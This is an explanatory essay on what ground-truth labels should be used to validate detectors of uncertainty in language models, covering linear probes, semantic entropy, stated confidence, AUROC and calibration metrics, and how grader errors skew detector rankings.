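# What Ground Truth Should Validate Detectors of Uncertainty Inside Language Models

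## Probes, labels and scores

An uncertainty detector is any method that scores how unsure a language model is about a question or its answer. Researchers build these detectors because a language model can write a false answer in the same fluent, confident prose as a true one. Some detectors sample many answers to the same question and compare them. Others prompt the model to state its confidence. A third kind, called a probe, is a small classifier that computes a score from the numbers the model produces internally while working out an answer.

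Nobody can observe a model's uncertainty directly, so each study checks its detector's scores against a substitute label, such as whether the answer was right or whether repeated answers agreed. These labels do not always match, and a detector that looks good against one can look poor against another.

### From a question to a hidden state

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To get the probability of a whole text, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, one multiplies the probabilities of its $n$ tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

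$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_{<i}),$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for everything that comes before token $t_i$.

Software runs the model, picks one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, then repeats this until the answer is complete. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can change from run to run, and asking the same question ten times can be informative.

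A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. One part of each layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and another part adds a transformation of what the vector already contains. The hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

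It matters which token a probe reads. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried the last token of the question and the last token of the finished answer. A probe at the first position has to forecast, because the model has not yet written an answer to assess. The two positions are easy to mix up. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared probes, repeated sampling and stated confidence on five small Qwen2.5 models. They report that an early version of their code kept recording after the model had begun to answer, so output tokens leaked into hidden states that were supposed to predate them. They fixed the bug and added a test for it.

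### Training a linear probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

To find the weights, a researcher runs the model on many questions, stores a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ for each, and attaches a label $y_i$ of 0 or 1. An optimizer then adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

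$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

The loss is small when the probe gives high values to cases labelled 1 and low values to cases labelled 0, and it grows steeply for confident mistakes. Training the probe does not change the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison fits because a probe takes readings without altering the model, but a thermometer comes with its scale already marked, while a probe gets its scale from the labels. Fitting the same formula to the same hidden states with different labels therefore produces a different probe.

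Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers, but Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing back to 2015 studies that read grammatical properties out of word vectors. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a model knows an answer. Their probe, called P(IK) for "I know", is a linear layer on a hidden state. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reuses it with accuracy labels and the cross-entropy loss. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues used semantic entropy as the label instead. More elaborate designs have since appeared. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 ways of summarizing a model's internal signals. They found that linear probes on raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat when training and test questions came from the same dataset. For the stronger signals, adding labelled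 examples beyond 128 to 256 produced only modest gains.

If a probe predicts its label well, the hidden states carry information about that label. But the model may not use that information, as Belinkov stresses, and the information may be only the topic of the question. Ghosh and colleagues checked for this by training a word-frequency classifier on the question text alone. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual-recall dataset, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than this classifier.

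### Scoring the result

The reported results mostly use two metrics. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a detector ranks answers. When the task is to catch wrong answers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) words this definition slightly differently. If a detector gives two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.1, it orders three of the four possible wrong-right pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order counts, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged.

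Calibration is about the values themselves. A detector is calibrated if, among the answers it rates 80% likely to be right, 80% are right. The common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used as its main measure. It sorts the $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

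$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on 60 answers, and 45 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If its stated confidence is 60% on another 40 answers and 24 are correct, the gap there is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the 100 answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

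A detector can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Something close to this happens in practice. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes GPT-3.5 as well calibrated on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA only because the questions were easy. The model kept stating the same high confidence and was usually right. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar effect on 842 harder test questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence, after rescaling, had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution, which measures how far accuracy within each group of similarly scored answers departs from overall accuracy. Most of the rescaled confidences were close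 to the average.

Computing AUROC requires labels showing which cases are positive, and computing ECE requires labels showing which answers are correct. Changing these labels can change the score even if the detector's output stays the same.

### Why there is nothing to read off

Anyone with access to a language model can inspect its next-token probabilities, but these mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. Kossen and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that divides its probability among the three is unsure how to word the answer, but may not be unsure of anything else. To get from token probabilities to uncertainty about the answer, a researcher has to decide what counts as the same answer, and then whether a tendency to produce an answer amounts to confidence in it.

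Researchers also lack an agreed concept of uncertainty. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a widely-known, yet vaguely-defined concept", and notes that some researchers separate it from lack of confidence while many treat the two as the same. Even with an agreed definition, a single case shows almost nothing about whether a model's confidence was right. If a model claims 80% confidence and turns out to be wrong, 80% may still have been the right figure. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that, for neural networks in general, measures such as ECE describe a whole test set and cannot assess one decision, and a true value of uncertainty to compare against is generally unavailable. For language models, *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "judge problem", because no one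 can say how uncertain the model should have been on a given question.

### Four labels for one question

An invented example shows what researchers use instead. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, with sampling. It answers Sydney eight times and Canberra, the correct answer, twice. Its single most likely answer is Sydney, and when asked how confident it is in that answer, it states 95%.

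| Label | What it records | Value here | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the answer "Sydney" is right | Wrong | Failure |
| Empirical accuracy | Share of the ten answers that are right | 0.2 | Mostly failure |
| Sampling agreement | Share of the ten giving the most common answer | 0.8 | Fairly certain |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the ten answers over distinct meanings | About 0.50 nats | Fairly certain |
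| Verbalized confidence | What the model states | 0.95 | Very certain |

Empirical accuracy is the correctness label applied to repeated answers, so four basic kinds remain. Semantic entropy is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 if all mean the same thing to about 2.30 if all differ in meaning, so 0.50 is toward the low end.

The detector should flag this question if the ground truth is correctness, but pass it under any of the other three. For a probe, this conflict also affects the training data. Training on correctness would pair the question's hidden state with the label for a wrong answer, while training on semantic entropy, with the threshold between low and high anywhere above 0.50, would pair the same hidden state with the label for certainty. Both probes could fit their training labels perfectly and still give opposite results for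 the question about Sydney.

Published results show the same pattern as this invented case. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.58, barely above chance, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. The low score counts less against semantic entropy than it seems to, because the measure was designed for a different kind of error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They explicitly excluded errors a model repeats because its training data contained them.

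### Target, criterion, stand-in

A label can play three roles, and much confusion comes from conflating them. It is the training target when researchers fit a probe to it, and the criterion when they score the finished detector against it. The criterion is also a stand-in for whatever the user wanted to know.

A probe's training target can differ from the criterion used to score it. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low, then scored them on how well they identified incorrect answers. Ghosh and colleagues also trained probes on high or low semantic entropy, but scored them against that same label. At the best layer, their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on factual recall. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy itself, across 30 combinations of task and model. These figures don't show that a probe outperforms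 semantic entropy, which takes more compute, because 0.88 measures how well the probes predict whether a model's answers will vary and 0.79 measures how well semantic entropy predicts whether an answer is wrong.

Researchers disagree about what the criterion should stand in for. Chen and colleagues consider the objection that uncertainty concerns a model's belief, so a good detector should report high confidence when training has given the model a firm false belief. They accept that measuring belief is useful in research but reject it for deployment, because a detector that accurately reports confidence in a false answer does not protect the reader. They add that the field has in effect already chosen correctness, since researchers compute AUROC against it.

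That last point is weaker than the rest, since researchers may habitually score against correctness only because answer keys are easy to get. But the practical argument seems right for someone deciding whether to print the answer "Sydney". An answer key would be a poor criterion for a scientist asking whether the model internally represents its own indecision.

### What a label attaches to

Labels also differ in what they describe. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as $U(\mathbf{x})$, a property of the question $\mathbf{x}$ alone, and confidence as $C(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{s})$, a property of the question together with one answer $\mathbf{s}$. Semantic entropy and sampling agreement describe the question, so in the Australia case they are 0.50 nats and 0.8 whichever city the model names. Correctness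 describes a particular answer and changes from wrong to right when the model says Canberra. Verbalized confidence also describes a particular answer when, as here, the model is rating one.

Before the model starts to answer, the hidden state is identical in all ten runs, so a probe reading it must give all ten the same score. If the probe is trained on whether those ten answers were correct, it gets the same vector labeled "right" twice and "wrong" eight times. The score that minimizes its loss on them is 0.2, so it learns empirical accuracy rather than the correctness of each answer. A probe reading the end of the answer could in principle give Canberra and Sydney different scores. Studies can mix question-level and answer-level labels. For example, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, read the hidden state at the last token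 of the question and treat the label as the question's risk, but derive that label from automatic ratings of the response the model went on to write.

Longer texts need to be scored in smaller units, since one paragraph can contain a correct date and an invented name. Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled fresh answers, and averaged the semantic entropy across questions to score the claim. They didn't regenerate each sentence and compare the versions because the model might write about family one time and career the next, which would look like uncertainty about the facts.

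*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens so that a probe can flag errors while the model is still writing. The labels cover entities such as names, dates and citations, and every token in an entity inherits its label. This is sometimes too coarse, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final digits are wrong. The researchers therefore trained the probe partly on its highest-scoring token in each labelled span, and in evaluation they used the highest token score as the entity's score.

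Any detector that works token by token needs such a rule to turn token scores into a score for a claim or an answer, and the choice of rule affects the result. *U-Space* (2026), which also computes uncertainty per token and can combine the values into one score, cites recent evidence that response length can be strongly associated with both uncertainty estimates and correctness. Taking the maximum over a whole answer would tend to give longer answers higher scores, because they have more tokens that could score high.

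## Correctness as the label

To label an answer right or wrong, a researcher needs a reference answer and a grader that compares the two. Let $g(x,s)$ be 1 if the grader accepts $s$ as an answer to question $x$, and 0 otherwise. Researchers have applied $g$ to four different things, and the resulting labels are not interchangeable.

### Four versions of the label

The simplest version grades the model's single most likely answer. The model answers once under greedy decoding, and the label is $g(x,\hat{s})$ for that answer $\hat{s}$. Greedy decoding doesn't always give the most likely whole answer, but researchers usually treat it as if it did. This label records whether someone who asks once, with sampling off, gets a right answer. It doesn't reflect how much probability the model gave that answer, so a model that puts 51% on Canberra gets the same label as one that puts 99% there.

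Empirical accuracy keeps that information. The researcher samples $K$ answers and takes the share that are right:

$$\hat{a}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(x,s_k).$$

This estimates how often the model gets the question right, but only roughly when $K$ is small. If the true rate is 0.2, the standard error is about 0.13 with ten answers and 0.07 with thirty. The value also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens.

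AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, so the scale needs a cutoff. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, counted a question as known if more than half the samples were right, though for hard maths problems they sometimes lowered the threshold to a quarter. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions with all five right or all five wrong. The Australia question, which the model gets right two times in ten, would have about a one in three chance of being kept. Dropping the mixed questions probably inflates every detector's score, because those questions are the hardest to classify.

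The label can also describe an answer that the researcher supplies. The model reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" without writing anything, and the label is 1 because the sentence is true. If a probe can predict this label, the model's hidden states differ between true and false sentences. The label does not depend on what the model itself would have answered, which in the Australia example would have been Sydney eight times in ten.

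In a long text, finally, each named entity can have its own label.

| What the grader judges | What the label settles | Value in the Australia example |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely answer | Whether the answer a user sees is right | 0 |
| Many sampled answers | How often the model gets the question right | 0.2 |
| A supplied answer | Whether a given text is true | 1 for Canberra, 0 for Sydney |
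| Each entity in a long text | Which parts of the text are wrong | 0 for the capital, 1 for a correct date in the same paragraph |

### How the practice began

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used two of these versions. To compute a score they called P(True), they gave the model a question with a proposed answer and had it choose between "True" and "False". The score is the probability the model assigns to "True", and the label is whether the proposed answer is right. When the prompt included no worked examples, most scores were near 50%.

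"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" added an output layer to a model to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The training labels came from sampling 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set held 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", so the layer learned to predict the fraction of right answers, here 20/30. On held-out trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86. The whole model was trained along with the new layer, whereas later probes read from an unchanged model.

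*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the set-up Azaria and Mitchell used in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They supplied true and false sentences to two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and stored the hidden states at five layers between the middle of the network and its end. They then trained a small neural network on these states to tell true sentences from false ones. The training sentences covered five topics and the test sentences covered a sixth, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about one subject.

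"Lying" is a loose term for this, since the model mostly read text rather than writing it. Ji and colleagues point out that the texts in such work did not all come from the model under study. They had the model write its own responses and combined three automatic metrics into a label. A response got a 1 if a language-inference model judged that the text supported it and its two other scores were above the median, and a 0 if it failed on all three. Because the rule uses medians, a response's label depends partly on how the other responses scored.

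### What speaks for correctness

Chen and colleagues argue for correctness as the label on practical grounds, because a deployed detector has to protect the reader from false answers, including those the model gives confidently.

Correctness also comes from outside the model. Even when a model grades its own answer, as Kadavath and colleagues put it, "its validity is nevertheless an external fact". This makes correctness a fairer standard for comparing detectors than the alternatives. If the criterion were semantic entropy, no probe could beat semantic entropy, because it would be scored against itself. With an answer key, researchers can score a probe, a sampling method and a stated confidence against the same standard.

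Correctness labels also let a developer measure how many correct answers are lost when a detector is used to reduce errors, which no measure of the model's indecision could show. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Without intervention, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. They then cut an answer off and replaced it with an admission of ignorance whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Accuracy on the attempted questions rose, but a meaningful reduction in errors also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

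### Luck and difficulty

A correctness label describes how a text relates to the world, so the model's state is only one of the things that determine it. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, the label for the answer "Canberra" would change from correct to incorrect, even though nothing inside the model had changed.

A model can also be right by luck. Kadavath and colleagues cite an example from Owain Evans in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picks numbers at random is right about three times in four, and its accuracy suggests that it mostly knows the answer. A detector that correctly reported a blind guess each time would be marked wrong on about three quarters of those answers.

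In practice, question difficulty is a more damaging confound. Some questions are too hard for almost every model, and a probe can learn to recognize them without learning anything about the model it is attached to. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. The score therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

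Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a larger version of this test. They trained probes to predict whether one model would be right from the hidden states of a different model that had read the same question. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, these outside probes matched the model's own probe on maths for all three models and on factual questions for two. One reason is that two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On the remaining questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on maths.

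How much better a probe predicts correctness than the question alone seems to vary by model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, its domain and how hard an annotator expected it to be. On 784 questions put to Qwen3-1.7B, using the hidden state improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers, a difference within the noise. On two trivia benchmarks, it improved accuracy by 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, two to six times the improvement for Qwen on the same benchmarks. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the Qwen and Gemma reports describe no similar training.

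Kazei also warns about test sets that mix easy old questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. On such a set, "correct" and "old" are nearly the same label, so a probe may do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

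A detector trained on correctness labels can work without the writer's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read text written by the others. Probes on the reading model typically had an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of what they achieved on that model's own text. This is useful for catching errors, but a probe on the reader cannot be measuring the writer's internal uncertainty.

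### Errors that come from recall

A correctness label is the same whether a model is wrong because it has nothing to recall or because it recalls something related but false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two birthplaces. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in its training data.

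To separate them, Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 unfinished sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each sentence under greedy decoding. The researchers then blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens could not draw on whatever the model had gathered there. If the output probabilities were $P$ before the block and $Q$ after it, they measured the shift by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

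$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)},\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

The divergence is zero when the block changes nothing and reaches its maximum when $P$ and $Q$ share no tokens. The cut-off was the average shift over all correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as association-driven, since the model had relied heavily on the name, and those below it counted as unassociated.

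LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's split was similar. For each kind of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested them on 200 of each, over five random splits. They also scored two simple signals that need no hidden states. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Detector | Association-driven errors | Unassociated errors |
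|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden states of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A detector based on the consistency of five sampled answers also did worse on association-driven errors, scoring 0.62 on them and 0.84 on the others. Training the model to refuse was less effective on these errors too. LLaMA refused 82% of new unassociated errors after training on errors of that kind, but only 33% of new association-driven errors after training on association-driven ones.

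### Recall or truth

From this, Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether its output is true. Part of this striking result follows from the sorting rule. By definition, an association-driven error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so any detector that works by measuring this dependence will miss such errors. The researchers concede this for their attention measurements, but reply that corrupting the hidden states of the name, or of the last token, also had similar effects on correct answers and association-driven errors. This is useful support for their conclusion, though both interventions disturb the same route from name to answer.

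The rule also applies its cut-off only to wrong answers. Every association-driven error therefore depends on the name more than average, while the 3,506 correct answers include some, perhaps many, that fall below the average. Part of the probe's 0.69 could come from detecting unusually strong dependence on the name, without any information about truth. A cleaner experiment would match each of these errors with a correct answer that depends on the name to the same degree.

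Ashuach and colleagues found their model-specific signal on factual questions but not in maths. They interpret this as a sign of memory retrieval, which fits the recall account well. But the within-question result from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* is harder to reconcile with that account, because two attempts at one problem start from the same question and only one is correct.

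The recall account is probably close to the truth for simple facts about people. It is less certain for hidden states in general, since Cheang and colleagues tested four relations on two fairly small models. Even if it holds only for simple facts, it matters for the choice of ground truth, because an accuracy probe that scores well may have learned to detect missing knowledge. A developer who mistakes that probe for a falsehood detector will trust it most on famous people and familiar topics, where it is weakest.

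### How the mix of errors sets the score

A single AUROC hides the split between kinds of error. Because it compares wrong answers with right ones in pairs, it is a weighted average whenever the correct answers stay fixed and the wrong ones fall into kinds with shares $\pi_k$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathrm{AUROC}_k .$$

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.60 on association-driven errors and 0.90 on all others. These numbers are invented because the calculation needs one probe's scores on both kinds of error, and Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each. In the LLaMA data, association-driven errors were 16% of all errors, so the probe's overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90, or about 0.85. On a test set where they make up half the errors, the same probe would get 0.75.

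The share of association-driven errors can also change which of two detectors scores higher. Suppose a second detector scores 0.70 on association-driven errors and 0.85 on the rest. If association-driven errors make up 16% of the total, it scores 0.83 overall and the first detector scores 0.85. If they make up 50%, it scores 0.78 and the first scores 0.75. The two tie when the share is one third. Two research groups whose data differ in this share could therefore use the same correctness label, grade every answer perfectly and still disagree about which detector is better.

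Shares do vary this much between datasets. Cheang and colleagues sorted their questions by the popularity of the person in each. For the least-known people, 1% of LLaMA's answers were association-driven errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the best-known, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were the kind that probes struggle to detect. Benchmarks full of obscure names will make detectors look better than they would on the people users mostly ask about.

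Refusals can also distort the mix of answers labeled wrong. Of the 784 answers in Kazei's main test, 235 were correct, 402 were wrong and 147 were refusals. A grader that only searches the text for the right answer would label the refusals wrong too. Kazei's probe separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94, so the two look quite different inside the model. A detector could therefore raise its score by spotting refusals, which readers can already see for themselves. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly found that existing methods detected cases it labels "unknown", which it does not count as hallucinations, more readily than confabulations. It recommends reporting the unknown cases separately, because a method can otherwise look good by detecting only those.

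### Names and dates checked by web search

Few long answers come with correctness labels, so Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to create them. They asked it to find the entities in each response and mark each entity as supported, not supported, or impossible to settle with the information available. They counted the last two marks as hallucinations, so a true but obscure fact can get the same label as an invented one. The marks are also imperfect; a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

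Some errors have no false entity to mark. In "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year are both real, and any mistake lies in linking them to a particular person. The annotating model often marked the whole phrase in such cases.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. That probe was trained together with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter the language model. A linear probe on the unaltered model scored 0.87, so most of the lead over semantic entropy does not depend on the adapters.

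The same annotation procedure produced the training and test labels, so the probe could learn from thousands of examples what Claude tends to mark as unsupported, including claims that a search can't confirm. Semantic entropy had no such examples, and if the model consistently gives a true fact that no web page confirms, semantic entropy will pass it and be marked wrong.

The baseline was also a weak version of semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. With this method, a change of topic can look like uncertainty about the facts, a problem Farquhar and colleagues had avoided.

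A test on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, is a fairer comparison. The probes were not trained on it, and its labels came from comparing final answers, not from web searches. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe's lead over semantic entropy shrank from 0.15 on the long factual answers to 0.07. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead of 0.13 disappeared, and semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.852 to 0.845. The change of subject may partly explain these results, since probes often do worse on unfamiliar material. The lead of 0.19 in the headline comparison is still best read as the advantage of a detector trained on the criterion used to score it over one that was not.

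## How grading errors change which detector looks best

Correctness labels can be wrong because the grader makes mistakes. If a model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the answer key is just "Canberra", a person would accept the answer, but the software in many published studies would reject it. Such errors often hurt some detectors more than others, and a detector can then rank first because its scores depend on the same irrelevant feature as the grader's mistakes.

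### Four ways to grade an answer

The graders that need the least computation count shared words. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing other words in between. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. The six-word answer about Canberra shares one word with the one-word reference, so its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29.

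The researcher then chooses a threshold. The answer counts as right at 0.1 and as wrong at 0.3 or 0.5. With a one-word key, any $n$-word answer that contains the key once scores $2/(n+1)$, so among right answers the score depends only on length. A full-sentence key causes the opposite mistake, where a wrong answer gets a high score. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 because it shares five of its six words with the correct sentence.

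Embedding graders use a small language model to turn both texts into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are, which again requires a threshold. A model judge is a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer and returns a verdict directly. This verdict depends on the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. People can also compare the texts, but this costs much more.

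Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text from a leading archive of language-processing research. For grading, 26 papers used a model judge, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or near-exact matching, 11 used embedding similarity and 6 used human labels. Ilia and Aziz could not tell how seven papers did their grading. Only 14 of the 61 papers that automated grading checked the grader against people.

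A yes-or-no label doesn't show which of these choices produced it. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports two gradings of the same 790 questions. Word overlap marked 25.9% of the answers correct and left another 36.5% ambiguous, while a small Llama judge marked 54.6% correct. One detector's AUROC was 0.571 under the first grading and 0.599 under the second, so a reader who saw only the AUROC couldn't tell that the share of answers marked correct had more than doubled.

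### Errors that shrink the differences

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what grading errors do to AUROC. Let $g$ be a detector's uncertainty score and $h$ the true label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$, the AUROC is then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(g_i<g_j\mid h_i=1,\,h_j=0).$$

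Researchers do not have $h$. They have the grader's label $\hat h$, so they measure the same probability over pairs that the grader marked right and wrong. Some of those pairs are not what they seem. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the detector's score once the true label is fixed, there are four cases:

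| Answer marked right | Answer marked wrong | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector scores the first as less uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | $ab$ | AUROC |
| Right | Right | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | 1 − AUROC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-0.5=(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5)(a+b-1).$$

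The factor $a+b-1$ is a property of the grader, so it is the same for every detector. If it is positive, all scores move toward 0.5 and their order stays the same.

For example, a grader might score ten right answers and ten wrong ones, and its only mistakes might be marking four of the right answers, chosen at random, as wrong. Every answer it marks right is right, so $a=1$. It marks 14 answers wrong, and 10 of them are actually wrong, so $b=10/14$ and the factor is 5/7. On average, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 will have a measured AUROC of 0.64.

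Santilli and colleagues call such an estimate "noisy but unbiased", which is true of the expected ranking but not of the scores. The smaller gap also means that chance can more easily reverse the order when the test set is small. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, saw a similar effect when they flipped 15% of their human labels at random. They scored five detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall in catching hallucinations. The scores ranged from 0.663 to 0.694 before the flips and from 0.607 to 0.620 afterward, and the worst detector became the best.

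The damage also depends on how hard the questions are. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the measured score as $\mathrm{AUROC}\cdot(1-2p)+p$ when a grader flips each label with probability $p$. This agrees with the formula above if right and wrong answers are equally common, and a 10% flip rate then removes a fifth of a detector's lead over chance. But if 90% of the answers are right, the same flip rate puts as many right answers as wrong ones in the "wrong" pile, so $b$ is 0.5 and about half of the lead disappears.

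### Errors that tilt the ranking

Now suppose that five of the ten right answers and five of the ten wrong ones are long, and the rest are short. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a detector that flags long answers as uncertain has an AUROC of 0.50. The grader again rejects four right answers, but this time all four are long, as might happen with ROUGE.

The grader has now marked six answers right, five of them short, and 14 wrong, nine of them long. Of the 84 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the length detector orders 45 in agreement with the grader's marks and ties on 34. With each tie counted as half, its measured AUROC is 62/84, or 0.74.

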